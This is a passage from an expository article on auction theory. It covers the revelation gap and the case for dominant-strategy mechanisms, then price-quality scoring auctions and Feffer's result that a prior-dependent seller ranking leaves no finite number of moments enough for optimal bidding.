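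A mechanism that isn't truthful can do much better. In the random proposer mechanism, a fair coin decides whether the buyer or the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer uses the prior to choose the price and does at least as well as under any other mechanism. Since each side proposes half the time, their combined gains average at least half of what the best mechanism for that prior would produce.

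The total gap applies to the worst prior and can exaggerate the practical difference. If values and costs are both uniform on [0, 1], the random proposer mechanism produces an average gain of 0.125, against 0.167 if every worthwhile trade took place. Posting a price of 0.5 and letting each side accept or refuse also produces 0.125, and that mechanism is truthful. But if all values and costs are below 0.5, for example, no trade takes place at that price, whereas proposers who know the market adjust their offers.

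### Bidders with a common budget

In Feng and Hartline's example, all bidders have the same publicly known budget, rather than the private budgets considered earlier. The designer wants the object to go to whoever values it most and cannot subsidise the bidders. Maskin (2000) showed that the all-pay auction is the best mechanism for every prior whose distribution function F is concave.

This auction is not equilibrium-invariant. With two bidders, a budget of 1 and values uniform on [0, 4], everyone with a value above 2 bids the whole budget, so bidders with values of 2.2 and 2.6 tie. If the distribution is instead F(v) = √(v/4), the cut-off rises to about 2.77, and the bidder with value 2.6 wins. Because the budget limits how far bids can separate strong bidders from weak ones, the best cut-off depends on how common strong bidders are. Bidders who know the prior reach that cut-off in equilibrium,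 so the designer does well here precisely because the ranking can change with the prior.

The main truthful alternative is the clinching auction, in which the price rises from zero and bidders buy shares in the object, or equivalently chances of winning it. At each price, a bidder secures whatever share the others can no longer afford. With two bidders who each have a budget of 1, neither secures anything below a price of 1 unless the other drops out, because each can afford the whole object. Above that price, each can afford only part of it, so the other secures the remainder.

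For values uniform on [0, 4], the winner's value averages 2.58 in the all-pay auction and 2.51 in the clinching auction, compared with 2 in a pure lottery. Feng and Hartline prove that the clinching auction always achieves at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best result. For values uniform on [0, 5.5], they show that the best truthful mechanism falls short of the best result by a factor of 1.013. The proven loss from requiring truthfulness is thus about 1%, but the bounds allow a much larger loss.

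### Selling with a single observation

Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, found a revenue gap between truthful and non-truthful mechanisms. A seller faces one buyer and has seen one sample from the distribution of the buyer's value. The buyer knows the distribution and their own value but not the sample. A seller limited to truthful mechanisms can do no better than offer the object at a price based on the sample, possibly chosen with some randomness.

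Hartline describes a simple alternative in which the seller sets the price at 0.824 times the sample, but the buyer must accept or refuse before seeing it. If values are uniform on [0, 1], the buyer knows that the price will average 0.412 and accepts with any value above that. The seller earns 0.412 × 0.588, or about 0.242, close to the 0.25 from the best fixed price, 0.5. If the buyer saw the price first, they would respond to the actual price instead of its average, and even the best multiple, 0.75, would earn the seller only 0.1875.

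The seller never learns the average value, but the sale still depends on it through the buyer's decision. The drawback is that a buyer can regret accepting. For example, a buyer with value 0.45 accepts, and then pays 0.74 if the sample turns out to be 0.9.

The table's guarantees for this problem apply to distributions with a monotone hazard rate, such as the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. This condition means that among bidders whose values are at least v, the density of values at v does not fall as v rises. Feng and colleagues also study the wider class of regular distributions, for which the virtual value defined earlier never falls as v rises. For this class, truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee more than 51% of the best revenue, under a technical assumption that rescaling all values doesn't change how the mechanism works. A different auction guarantees at least 54%. The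 buyer bids, wins if the bid exceeds the sample, and pays a fixed fraction of the smaller of the two whether or not they win.

Feng and colleagues design mechanisms that earn more than truthful ones by using what the buyer knows about the prior. They acknowledge that this is a drawback, because a truthful mechanism doesn't require anyone to know the prior.

### Revenue when nobody knows the prior

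If neither the seller nor the bidders know the prior, a truthful auction is the natural choice, but it can give up revenue. A seller who knew a regular prior shared by all bidders would run a second-price auction with the best reserve price, below which the object stays unsold. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in that auction too, so the lost revenue comes from the seller not knowing the best reserve price rather than from bids that ignore the prior.

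For two bidders with uniform values, the second-price auction earns 1/3 without a reserve and 5/12 with the best one, so a seller who doesn't know the prior gets 80% of the best revenue. With n bidders and any regular distribution, the share is at least 1 − 1/n. Hartline derives this bound from a theorem of Bulow and Klemperer (1996), by which a second-price auction with one extra bidder and no reserve earns at least as much as the best auction for the original bidders. The second-price auction with n bidders therefore earns at least as much as the best auction with n − 1. The best auction with n − 1 bidders earns at least 1 − 1/n of what the best auction with n earns, because a seller could replace the missing bidder with a randomly drawn value, run the n-bidder auction and keep the real bidders' payments.

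Allouah and Besbes studied whether any dominant-strategy auction can beat the second-price auction's revenue guarantee with two bidders. If the seller knows only that the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, none can, and the second-price auction guarantees 71.53% of the best revenue possible with a known distribution. For regular distributions it guarantees 50%, and no dominant-strategy auction in the broad class they study can guarantee more than 55.6%. With no restriction on the distribution, no auction in that class guarantees any positive share.

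The best auction for regular distributions is still unknown. The highest guarantee that Hartline reports is 52.5%, from Anunrojwong (2026). This is a small improvement, and to get it the seller must give up the efficient ranking by sometimes selling to the bidder with the lower value.

If the bidders do know the distribution, a seller can in theory recover all the lost revenue by getting them to reveal it. Caillaud and Robert (2005) designed a dynamic auction that does this. Other schemes have bidders report their beliefs about each other and then check the reports against one another. Feng and Hartline object that such schemes "take the model of Bayes-Nash equilibrium too literally" and would be fragile in practice. A bidder who is slightly wrong about the prior, or about how carefully the others have thought about it, could disrupt these schemes.

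### Are dominant strategies the safest choice?

Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, used that kind of doubt to defend dominant strategies. Their seller has an estimate of how values are distributed but no idea what the bidders believe about one another, and judges each auction by its expected revenue under the worst possible beliefs. Under a regularity condition on the distribution, the best dominant-strategy auction does at least as well by this standard as any other. Allouah and Besbes cite this result as a formal foundation for assuming dominant strategies.

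This is consistent with the revelation-gap results, which rest on a different assumption about bidders. Feng and his co-authors assume that bidders know the true prior, so the designer gains by letting them use it. Chung and Ely allow bidders' beliefs to be badly wrong, and a seller who lets such beliefs influence the outcome may earn less.

Judging an auction only by its worst case is also open to criticism. Suppose a seller running a second-price auction thinks a bidder's rival is equally likely to have a value above or below 0.5. The seller offers the bidder a ticket for 0.11 that pays 0.20 if the rival reports more than 0.5. A bidder who shares the seller's estimate refuses. A bidder who thinks the rival has a 70% chance of being above 0.5 expects the ticket to pay 0.14 and buys it, and the seller expects to make 0.01. The ticket gives neither the bidder nor the rival a new reason to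 lie, because its payout depends only on the rival's report and the rival gains nothing from it.

So by the seller's estimate, adding the ticket never lowers revenue and sometimes raises it. The two auctions tie in the worst case only because the worst beliefs are those under which nobody buys the ticket. *(No) Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (Börgers, 2017) makes a similar objection. But the seller's gain here comes from selling bets to bidders whose beliefs the seller considers mistaken, and bidders might learn to refuse them.

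Zhou (2025) makes the point more generally. An auctioneer cares about payments, not bidders' beliefs, but learning those beliefs can still help because it can loosen the incentive constraints and allow a better allocation. Zhou's main theorems give conditions on those constraints under which the designer can ignore bidders' beliefs and still achieve the best worst-case result.

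## Why can the ranking of sellers change when bids combine price and quality?

Feffer notes that public procurement is almost always pay-as-bid, meaning the winner supplies what it offered at the price it asked. Sellers therefore shade their bids, and how much they shade depends on the prior. The ranking still stays fixed if the buyer looks only at price and each seller's type is a single cost. But many buyers also care about quality, and one seller may be good at providing a basic version cheaply while another is good at improving it. Under some rules for combining price and quality, which of them wins depends on how strong the rest of the industry is.

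### Costs and scoring rules

In Feffer's model, a buyer awards one contract to one of two sellers. A contract consists of a price p and a quality q between 0 and 1. Delivering quality q costs a seller

m · q^η + f,

where f is the cost of the most basic version and m determines how much quality adds to it. The exponent η is at least 1 and is the same for both sellers. Each seller's type is the pair (m, f), which only that seller knows, and both types come independently from the same prior.

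The examples below use η = 2 and two sellers. Seller A has m = 1 and f = 1. Seller B has m = 2 and f = 0.9565, so B can supply the basic version slightly more cheaply but pays twice as much for any improvement. Supplying quality 0.5 costs A 1.25 and B about 1.46.

Before the sellers bid, the buyer announces a scoring rule, a formula that turns a price and a quality into one number. Feffer lists three families of rules that buyers use in practice. The table gives a simple example of each, written so that the lowest score wins (Feffer reverses the signs so that the highest wins).

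| Family | Score | Score of a bid with price 1.2 and quality 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasilinear | p − q | 0.7 |
| Price-quality ratio | p / q | 2.4 |
| Quality discount | p(2 − q) | 1.8 |

A quasilinear rule scores each bid as p − φ(q), where p is the price and φ(q) is the money value the buyer places on quality q. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, give the example of American highway contracts, where the authorities add a charge to each bid for every day the roadworks would take. A price-quality ratio compares sellers by their price per unit of quality.

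A quality discount rule multiplies the price p by Q̄ − q, where q is quality and Q̄ is a constant above 1 (2 in the examples). The same improvement in quality therefore takes more off a high price than off a low one. Feffer says this rule doesn't correspond to any natural government priority, though sellers can still understand it.

In both first-score and second-score auctions, the seller with the best score wins. The winner of a first-score auction delivers exactly the price and quality it bid, while the winner of a second-score auction may deliver any contract whose score matches that of the second-best bid.

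### Choosing a contract for each score

A bid now has two parts, price and quality. Hanazono, Hirose and colleagues (2016), in *Theory, Identification, and Estimation for Scoring Auctions*, simplify the seller's problem by splitting it into two steps. The seller first works out the most profitable contract for every possible score, then decides which score to bid. The steps can be separated because a seller's chance of winning depends only on its score, so among contracts with the same score, the seller should always offer the most profitable one.

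Take the quality discount rule, and call p(2 − q) the discounted price. A seller aiming for a discounted price of s can charge s/(2 − q), so its profit if it wins is

s/(2 − q) − mq² − f.

If A aims for 2.1, it can charge 1.05 for the basic version and make a profit of 0.05. With quality 0.7, it can charge 1.62, but its cost rises to 1.49, leaving about 0.13. The best choice lies between these, where the extra price for a little more quality just equals the extra cost:

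s/(2 − q)² = 2mq.

This gives A a quality of about 0.42, a price of 1.33 and a profit of 0.153. The profit from the best contract at score s is u(s). Under this rule, a higher discounted price makes a bid less likely to win but more profitable if it does.

Feffer repeatedly uses the fact that the fixed cost f does not appear in the condition for the best quality. Sellers with the same quality-cost parameter m therefore choose the same contract at any given score, whatever their fixed costs. Between two such sellers, the one with the lower f always bids the better score. The ranking can change only between sellers with different values of m.

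A seller's break-even contract is the best-scoring contract it can offer without making a loss. Setting the profit to zero and combining this with the condition for the best quality gives

q = (2 − √(4 − 3f/m)) / 3.

For A, the square root is exactly 1, so the break-even quality is 1/3. The price is 1.11 and the discounted price is 50/27, or about 1.852. For B, the break-even quality is 0.13 and the price is 0.99, but the discounted price is also about 1.852. The two contracts are very different but practically equal under the buyer's rule.

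### Break-even bids in the second-score auction

In a second-score auction, each seller's best strategy is to bid its break-even contract. *Procurement Auctions with General Price-Quality Evaluation* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and Tsuruoka, 2013) proves this with much the same argument used to show that truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction. A seller's own score determines only whether it wins, and its profit if it wins depends on its rival's score, which it can't influence.

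For example, if A bids a discounted price of 1.80 instead of its break-even 1.852 and the rival bids 1.82, A wins but loses about 0.02 even with the best contract at 1.82. If A bids 2.00 and the rival bids 1.90, A misses a contract that would have earned it about 0.03.

This result depends on the winner's freedom to choose its own contract. If B narrowly beat A and had to deliver A's break-even contract, with quality 1/3 at a price of 1.11, B would lose about 0.07. Under the second-score rule, B only has to match A's score, which it can do with a cheaper, more basic contract.

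The argument holds as long as each seller has a well-defined break-even score. Hanazono and his co-authors point out that types can therefore have any number of dimensions and one seller's costs can be correlated with another's. Since the break-even score depends on a seller's costs and the scoring rule, the prior does not affect the bids, and the second-score auction ranks sellers in the same order whatever the prior.

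### When one number is enough

The theory of scoring auctions began with Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). Che assumed a quasilinear scoring rule and gave each seller a single private cost parameter. He showed that first-score and second-score auctions then give the buyer the same expected utility if the scoring rule reflects the buyer's true preferences.

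If each seller has only one private number, all equilibrium offers lie on a single curve of price against quality. Asker and Cantillon considered this a severe limitation for a model meant to match real bids, so they allowed a seller's private information to have several dimensions. The cheapest supplier of the basic version then need not be the cheapest at improving it. They found that under a quasilinear rule, a single number, which they called the pseudotype, still determines how a seller competes.

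Under the rule p − q, a seller that wins with score s receives s plus one unit of money per unit of quality. Its profit is therefore

s + q − mq² − f.

The best quality is 1/(2m), which does not depend on s, so A always offers quality 0.5 and B always offers 0.25. Each seller's net cost is its cost minus the value of the quality it offers, which is 0.75 for A and about 0.83 for B. A's profit is s − 0.75, the same as for a seller with a cost of 0.75 in an auction on price alone. This net cost is A's pseudotype, though Asker and Cantillon define it with the opposite sign, as a surplus. In a first-score auction between sellers drawn from the same population, a lower net cost always means a better bid, so A beats B under every prior.

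Asker and Cantillon show that in every equilibrium, all types with the same pseudotype have the same chance of winning and the same expected score to deliver, apart from exceptional cases with zero probability.

The result also requires sellers' types to be independent. If costs were correlated across sellers, a seller could use its own m and f to guess its rival's costs. Two sellers with the same net cost might then form different guesses and bid differently.

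The quasilinear form matters because it makes the best quality independent of the score. Under other scoring rules, a seller that aims for a less competitive score generally chooses a different quality, and its effective cost changes too. In 2016, Hanazono and co-authors extended the analysis to a broad class of such rules. They found a unique symmetric equilibrium of the first-score auction in which sellers with higher costs bid worse scores, under conditions that include a fixed cost added to a seller's other costs. Their counterpart to the pseudotype depends on the score as well as on the seller's costs.

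### Choosing a score in the first-score auction

In a first-score auction, a seller still has to decide how far above its break-even score to bid. Let H(s) be the probability that the rival's discounted price is at most s, and let h(s) be the density. The seller's expected profit is u(s) · (1 − H(s)). As in the first-price auction, the best bid balances the extra profit from asking for more against the greater risk of losing, so

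u(s) / u′(s) = (1 − H(s)) / h(s).

This is Hanazono and colleagues' condition for the case of two sellers. The right-hand side describes the competition and is the same for A and B. The left-hand side is the seller's profit divided by its marginal profit, which is the extra profit from a slightly higher score. This ratio measures how much the seller stands to lose relative to what it could gain by asking for more.

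| At a discounted price of 2.1 | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Price | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Profit | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Marginal profit | 0.633 | 0.542 |
| Profit / marginal profit | 0.241 | 0.247 |

Suppose the prior makes 2.1 A's best bid. The right-hand side of the condition must then equal 0.241 at that score. B's ratio there is 0.247, so B has more to lose than A, relative to the gain, from asking for a little more. B therefore shades less, bids below 2.1 and wins, even though the two sellers would nearly tie in a second-score auction.

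### The same two sellers under different competition

A small increase in B's fixed cost is enough to make the winner depend on the prior. If B's fixed cost is 0.958 instead of 0.9565, its break-even discounted price rises to about 1.855. A's is 1.852, so A is now slightly stronger by that measure.

To compare the two sellers at other scores, it helps to rearrange the condition. In 2013, Hanazono and colleagues defined a seller's effective cost as s − u(s)/u′(s). Under the quality discount rule this comes to

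(mq² + f)(2 − q),

which is the cost of the seller's chosen contract, discounted in the same way as its price. The seller with the lower effective cost at a given score has the larger ratio of profit to marginal profit there, and so has more reason to bid below it.

| Discounted price | A's effective cost | B's effective cost (f = 0.958) | Seller with the lower cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.95 | 1.8528 | 1.8548 | A |
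| 2.00 | 1.8541 | 1.8551 | A |
| 2.05 | 1.8561 | 1.8555 | B |
| 2.10 | 1.8589 | 1.8560 | B |

A wins if strong competition pushes both bids below about 2.03, but B wins if competition is weak and both bid above that level.

Suppose that, under one prior, the weakest type of seller breaks even at 2.25 and the rival's equilibrium discounted price is spread evenly up to that level. The chance of winning with a discounted price of s is then proportional to 2.25 − s, so a seller's best discounted price is halfway between 2.25 and its effective cost. A's is 2.0531 and B's is 2.0528, so B wins with the lower one.

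Now suppose strong sellers are more common, so the rival's price is distributed like the lowest of three draws from an even spread up to 2.25. The chance of winning is proportional to (2.25 − s)³, and the best bid lies only a quarter of the way from the effective cost to 2.25. A bids 1.9521 and B bids 1.9536, so A wins. A suitable prior can produce either pattern of bids, because the prior determines how common sellers are at each level of cost.

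| Auction | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-score | B wins | A wins |
| Second-score | A wins | A wins |

These margins are tiny. For a seller with m = 2, the prior can change who wins against A only if the seller's fixed cost is between about 0.9565 and 0.967, a range of about 1%. Below that range the seller beats A at any level of competition, and above it the seller loses to A at every score up to 2.25. The example stops at 2.25 because at higher scores A would switch to the maximum quality of 1, and the theory's usual assumptions exclude such jumps.

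### Cheap quality and the incentive to shade

A's marginal profit is higher than B's because A offers better quality. When the discounted price rises by 0.01, a seller offering quality q can charge 0.01/(2 − q) more, which is a larger increase if q is high. But how much a seller shades depends on the ratio between profit and marginal profit. Since A's profit is also higher than B's, A's higher marginal profit alone doesn't show that A shades more.

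Suppose that neither seller could change its quality from the break-even level. As the discounted price rose from 1.852 to 2.1, each seller's profit would grow linearly, A's by 0.60 per unit and B's by about 0.54. Profit divided by marginal profit would equal the distance from the break-even score, which is 0.248 for both, so the sellers would shade their bids equally and tie.

The difference appears once the sellers can adjust their quality. At 2.1, A raises its quality from 0.33 to 0.42, while B, for whom quality is expensive, goes only from 0.13 to 0.15. Compared with keeping quality fixed, A's adjustment raises its profit by about 3% but its marginal profit by about 6%, which lowers its ratio from 0.248 to 0.241. B's adjustment is so small that its ratio falls only to 0.247. Because A can add quality cheaply, it gains more from a laxer score and is more willing to risk losing the contract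 to get one.

Hanazono and colleagues observe that a scoring auction is mathematically similar to a price-only auction in which bidders are not risk-neutral. The sellers here care only about average profit, but their profit is not a straight-line function of the score. A's profit rises at an increasing rate as the score gets laxer, just as a risk-loving bidder's satisfaction does as profit grows. B's profit is closer to a straight line. As with bidders who differ in risk aversion, shading less makes up for a small disadvantage only when competition is weak.

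### Accelerating profit without a change of ranking

Under a price-quality ratio, sellers' profits also rise at an increasing rate as the price per unit of quality goes up, because a seller can respond to a higher price by supplying more units. The 2013 paper shows that sellers therefore bid less aggressively in first-score auctions than in second-score auctions under this rule, and the buyer expects to pay more per unit of quality. With Feffer's cost function, however, the ranking stays fixed.

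For η = 2, a seller that receives s per unit of quality chooses q = s/(2m), as long as this is below the maximum of 1, and earns

u(s) = s²/(4m) − f = (1/m) · (s²/4 − mf).

Consider seller C, with m = 2 and f = 0.4, and seller D, with m = 4 and f = 0.2. The product mf is 0.8 for both, so C earns twice as much as D at every score. At s = 2, for example, C supplies quality 0.5 and earns 0.10, while D supplies quality 0.25 and earns 0.05. C's marginal profit is also twice D's, so both have the same ratio of profit to marginal profit and always bid the same score. More generally, the seller with the lower mf wins under every prior.

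This is a case of a more general result in the 2013 paper. Two sellers choose the same score if one's profit is a constant multiple of the other's at every score. A and B don't meet this condition under the quality discount rule because A's profit grows faster than B's by a factor that changes with the score.

A rule can keep its ranking of sellers fixed without being quasilinear, as the price-quality ratio does. This is consistent with Asker and Cantillon's statement that only quasilinear rules let a single number capture a seller's preferences when types have several dimensions, because they also allow for auctions in which losers pay. C and D would have different preferences in those auctions, since C gains twice as much from winning as D and would accept a larger payment when it loses in return for the same chance of winning. In a first-score auction losers pay nothing, so this difference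 never affects C's and D's bids. The 2024 version of Feffer's paper gives a test for whether a rule keeps its ranking fixed, using only the break-even contracts.

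## How much must a bidder know about the prior?

When the ranking of sellers changes with the prior, each seller needs to know more about the prior to bid well. Feffer proves that in a first-score auction with a fixed ranking, a seller can work out its equilibrium bid from two averages over the distribution of rivals' types, but that no finite number of averages is enough if the ranking is not fixed. The proofs are in the 2024 version of the paper. Feffer restates the result in the abstract of the revised version and calls the number of averages needed "belief precision".

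### Counting moments

A moment is the average, over the type distribution, of some fixed bounded function of the type. The average fixed cost in an industry is a moment. So is the share of firms whose fixed cost is below 0.5, because it is the average of a function that equals 1 for those firms and 0 for the rest. For a prior with density g and a function ζ, the moment is

M(g) = ∫ ζ(τ) g(τ) dτ.

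Feffer uses moments to approximate what a firm could find out by sampling the industry, and ignores the noise that real samples would have.

A type plays an n-moment strategy if its equilibrium bid is a function of the same n moments of the prior, whatever the prior is. Different types may use different moments. Feffer is interested in these strategies because of coarse beliefs equilibrium, in which each bidder's bid is best under every belief consistent with the limited facts the bidder has learned.

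The ordinary first-price auction has a 2-moment strategy. A bidder with value v bids the rival's average value when that value is below v, which is one moment divided by another.

| | Uniform prior | F(v) = v² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the rival's value, counting values above 0.6 as zero | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| Probability that the rival's value is below 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| First-price bid (the ratio) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

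The top row is also the all-pay bid, so an all-pay bidder needs only one moment. A second-price bidder needs none.

The first-price bid is a single conditional mean, and a bidder who could learn that number would need nothing else. But a conditional mean is not a moment, because the size of the group it averages over changes with the prior. No other single moment can replace the two in the table either. Suppose the bid depended on just one moment. Starting from the uniform prior, we can move 0.1 of probability evenly from the values above 0.6, half of it to values close to 0.2 and half to values close to 0.4. The bid stays at 0.30, because the added values average 0.30. The moment must stay the same too. If it changed, the bid would have to be 0.30 for every nearby value of the moment, and then no small change to the uniform prior could alter the bid, but some small changes do.

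A given shift of probability changes a moment by the same amount under every prior. So this shift would also have to leave the bid unchanged under F(v) = v². But it lowers the bid from 0.40 to about 0.38, because the added values average less than 0.40. Feffer's proof that sellers in a first-score auction need at least two moments uses the same kind of shift.

The two moments depend on the bidder's own value, and more familiar statistics such as the mean and range cannot replace them. Suppose one prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and another is bunched tightly and symmetrically around 0.5, with a little probability spread over the rest of that interval. Both have the same mean and range, but a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.30 under the uniform prior and almost 0.50 under the other. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) studies bidders who know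 only the mean and range of rivals' bids. Many distributions have the same mean and range, and no bid is best against all of them, so the model assumes that bidders minimise their maximal loss. The same paper likens a Bayesian prior to an infinite sequence of beliefs about moments. Feffer's result concerns how much of that sequence a bidder needs to bid exactly optimally, if the bidder can choose the moments.

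### Imitating a seller with a higher fixed cost

Feffer's Proposition 2 reduces a seller's choice of price and quality in a first-score auction to a problem much like bidding in a first-price auction. Each seller bids the break-even contract of an imaginary seller with the same m and a higher fixed cost, which is a conditional mean.

A seller's fixed cost doesn't affect which contract is best at a given score. In the earlier quality discount example, seller A (m = 1, f = 1) bids a discounted price of 2.053 when competition is weak, and earns 0.123 if it wins. A seller with m = 1 and a fixed cost of 1.123 would choose the same contract at that score and earn nothing, so A's bid is that seller's break-even contract. Choosing how much to shade is therefore the same as choosing which fixed cost to imitate, and the profit from winning is the imitated fixed cost minus the true one.

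Only scores decide who wins, so A's problem doesn't change if each rival type is replaced with a seller that has A's own m and bids the same score. The equivalent fixed cost of a type τ, written ρₘ(τ), is the fixed cost of the seller that replaces it. For example, seller B has m = 2 and f = 0.958. When competition is weak, a seller with A's m of 1 would need a fixed cost of 0.9996 to bid the same score as B, so B's equivalent fixed cost for A is 0.9996. Some equivalent fixed costs lie outside the range that real sellers have, but the argument still holds because the replacements are imaginary.

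After the replacement, all sellers have the same m and differ only in their fixed costs. Let b = p − mq^η be what remains of the price after paying for quality. The winner's profit is b − f, and a less competitive score always leaves a higher b. The sellers might as well be bidding b in an auction on price alone, with f as their cost. In such an auction, each seller bids the average of the rival's cost over the cases where it is higher than its own. The fixed cost to imitate, which Feffer writes as f₍₂₎, is therefore

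f₍₂₎ = E[ρₘ(τ) | ρₘ(τ) ≥ f].

This is the runner-up's expected fixed cost, given that the seller wins, after converting the runner-up's costs to the seller's m.

The formula matches A's bid. When competition is weak, the rivals A beats have discounted prices spread evenly between 2.053 and 2.25. Their equivalent fixed costs run from 1 to 1.25 and average 1.123, which is the fixed cost A imitates. When competition is fierce, A bids 1.952 and imitates a fixed cost of 1.061.

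Proposition 2 holds whether or not the ranking is fixed, but it doesn't always give a way to compute the bid. To find a rival's equivalent fixed cost, a seller must know which types bid the same score, and that depends on everyone's equilibrium bids, including its own. Finding the equilibrium then means solving a fixed-point problem, as Hanazono and colleagues showed in 2016.

### Why a fixed ranking leaves only two moments

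A fixed ranking removes this circularity. If two types tie under one prior, they tie under all of them, so a rival's equivalent fixed cost is the same under every prior. A seller can work out ρₘ once, and its imitated fixed cost is then

f₍₂₎ = ∫_L ρₘ(τ) g(τ) dτ / ∫_L g(τ) dτ,

where L is the set of types that the seller beats or ties with. Neither ρₘ nor L depends on the prior, so both integrals are moments.

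Under the price-quality ratio with η = 2, for example, the lower product mf always wins, so a rival with costs m′ and f′ has an equivalent fixed cost of m′f′/m. Seller C has m = 2 and f = 0.4, a product of 0.8. Suppose the rival's product is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. It exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.4, and its average is 0.36 if products below 0.8 count as zero. Dividing 0.36 by 0.4 gives 0.9, and dividing that by C's m of 2 gives 0.45, so C imitates a seller with m = 2 and a fixed cost of 0.45.

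*Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a seller's break-even score under this rule is its lowest possible average cost per unit of quality, like the break-even price of a firm in a competitive market. For the seller that C imitates, the average cost is (2q² + 0.45)/q, which reaches its minimum of about 1.90 at a quality of about 0.47. C therefore offers quality 0.47 at a price of 0.90 and earns 0.05 if it wins. Seller D, with m = 4 and f = 0.2, has the same product mf = 0.8 as C. It bids as if its fixed cost were 0.225, and offers half as much quality as C at half the price.

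Any other prior with the same two moments leads C to the same bid. For instance, 40% of rivals could have a product very close to 0.9 and the rest anywhere below 0.8. C doesn't need to know how strong its stronger rivals are, or whether the weaker ones have a high m or a high f. But a seller with a different product needs different moments, because it divides its rivals at a different point. Predicting every seller's bid would require a pair of moments for each product, which would amount to knowing the whole distribution of mf.

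Feffer calls the result "fairly trivial" for the simplest quasilinear auctions, since using net costs already reduces them to auctions on price alone. The result is less trivial when bids are scored by the price-quality ratio, because the best quality then changes with the score.

Under the quality discount rule, A's imitated fixed cost at any given prior is still one average divided by another, but the function being averaged changes with the prior. A would therefore have to know the prior already to know which two averages to look up. For example, B's equivalent fixed cost for A is 0.9996 when competition is weak and 1.0012 when it is fierce. Since A's own fixed cost is 1, A beats B only when competition is fierce.

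### How a bid responds to small changes in the prior

This leaves open whether A needs to know the whole prior or whether a limited number of moments, such as 10 or 100, would be enough to keep track of a shifting ranking. Feffer rules out the second possibility by studying how a seller's bid responds when a little probability moves from some types to others.

Suppose that type θ has an n-moment strategy using the functions ζ₁, …, ζₙ. Adding a small amount of probability at type τ changes the first moment in proportion to ζ₁(τ), the next in proportion to ζ₂(τ), and so on. The effect on θ's score, per unit of probability added at τ, is

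ψ(τ) = w₁ζ₁(τ) + … + wₙζₙ(τ),

where each weight w is the rate at which the score changes with the corresponding moment. Probabilities must add up to 1, so anything added at one type has to come from others, and only differences between values of ψ matter. When the prior changes, the weights may change, but the functions ζ₁, …, ζₙ do not. The response function ψ is therefore always a mixture of the same n ingredients.

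Consider a first-price bidder with value 0.6. If a small amount of probability moves from rival values above 0.6 to a value x below 0.6, the bid changes by (x − 0.3)/0.6 per unit of probability moved under the uniform prior, and by (x − 0.4)/0.36 under F(v) = v². For example, moving 0.01 of probability to just below 0.6 raises the bid by about 0.005 under the uniform prior. Moving probability among values above 0.6 does not change the bid under either prior.

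Feffer's Lemma 1 generalises two features of this example. The first is that ψ is constant over the types that beat θ, so shifting probability among them does not change θ's bid. This follows from Proposition 2, because the imitated fixed cost is an average over only the types that θ beats. Their bids depend on the types that they beat, and so on down to the weakest seller, which bids its break-even contract.

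The other feature is that ψ takes a different value at types that θ narrowly beats than at types that beat θ, so θ's bid changes if probability moves from types that beat θ to types it narrowly beats. In the first-price example, ψ is close to 0.5 just below 0.6 and zero above it. The difference need not hold for types that θ beats by more. ψ is also zero at x = 0.3, because adding a rival whose value equals the current average leaves the average unchanged.

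In procurement, a rival that θ narrowly beats has an equivalent fixed cost just above θ's own, and so below the average that θ imitates. Adding more such rivals lowers that average and makes θ bid more competitively. But adding them might also change the ranking, which would change other rivals' equivalent fixed costs and could in principle raise the average again.

Feffer answers that sellers cannot all become weaker relative to one another. If θ kept its bid, every type tied with θ would keep its bid too, since they all face the same trade-off at that score. For each tied type, rivals' equivalent fixed costs would then have to rise on average. But when one seller becomes weaker relative to another, the other becomes relatively stronger, and Feffer argues that these changes cancel out.

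The printed proof omits a weight when it adds up the changes. Considering only a thin enough band of types just weaker than θ fixes the error. Sellers weaker than the whole band don't change their bids, because nothing has changed among the types they beat. Only the equivalent fixed costs of types inside the band can change, and the band contains too few types to cancel the direct effect.

### Why no finite number of moments is enough

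If the ranking does change with the prior, the boundary between the types that beat some type θ and the types that lose to it must move. Let θ be seller A under the quality discount rule, and consider only rivals with m = 2. A beats those whose fixed cost is above 0.9584 when competition is weak, and those above 0.9569 when it is fierce. If one prior gradually blends into the other, the boundary moves continuously from one value to the other.

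To show that two moments of the prior are not enough, we can use four intermediate priors, with fixed-cost boundaries at 0.9584, 0.9579, 0.9574 and 0.9569. For each prior, we choose a rival whose fixed cost is just above the boundary, so that A narrowly beats it, and call these rivals τ₁ to τ₄. Under prior 1, A beats τ₁ but loses to the other three, whose fixed costs are lower. Under prior 2, A beats τ₂ but loses to τ₃ and τ₄.

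The table shows how A's score responds to probability added at each rival. By Lemma 1, this response under prior 1 has one value, a₁, at all the rivals that beat A, and a different value, b₁, at τ₁. The same goes for the other priors. A dot marks a value the lemma doesn't determine.

| Probability added at | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 | Prior 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ₁ | b₁ | · | · | · |
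| τ₂ | a₁ | b₂ | · | · |
| τ₃ | a₁ | a₂ | b₃ | · |
| τ₄ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₄ |

If we subtract from each row the row below it, the first resulting row begins with b₁ − a₁, which is not zero. The second begins with a zero followed by b₂ − a₂, and the third with two zeros followed by b₃ − a₃. None of these rows is a combination of the other two.

If A's bid depended on only two moments, this would be impossible. Each rival τ would enter the table only through ζ₁(τ) and ζ₂(τ), which would multiply the same weights for every rival. Every row of the table, and every difference between rows, would then be a linear combination of the same two rows of weights. Among any three such combinations, at least one is a linear combination of the others.

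The same argument works for any number of moments. With n moments, we can choose n + 2 priors and n + 2 rivals. The resulting table has at least n + 1 linearly independent rows, but a table produced from n moments can have at most n.

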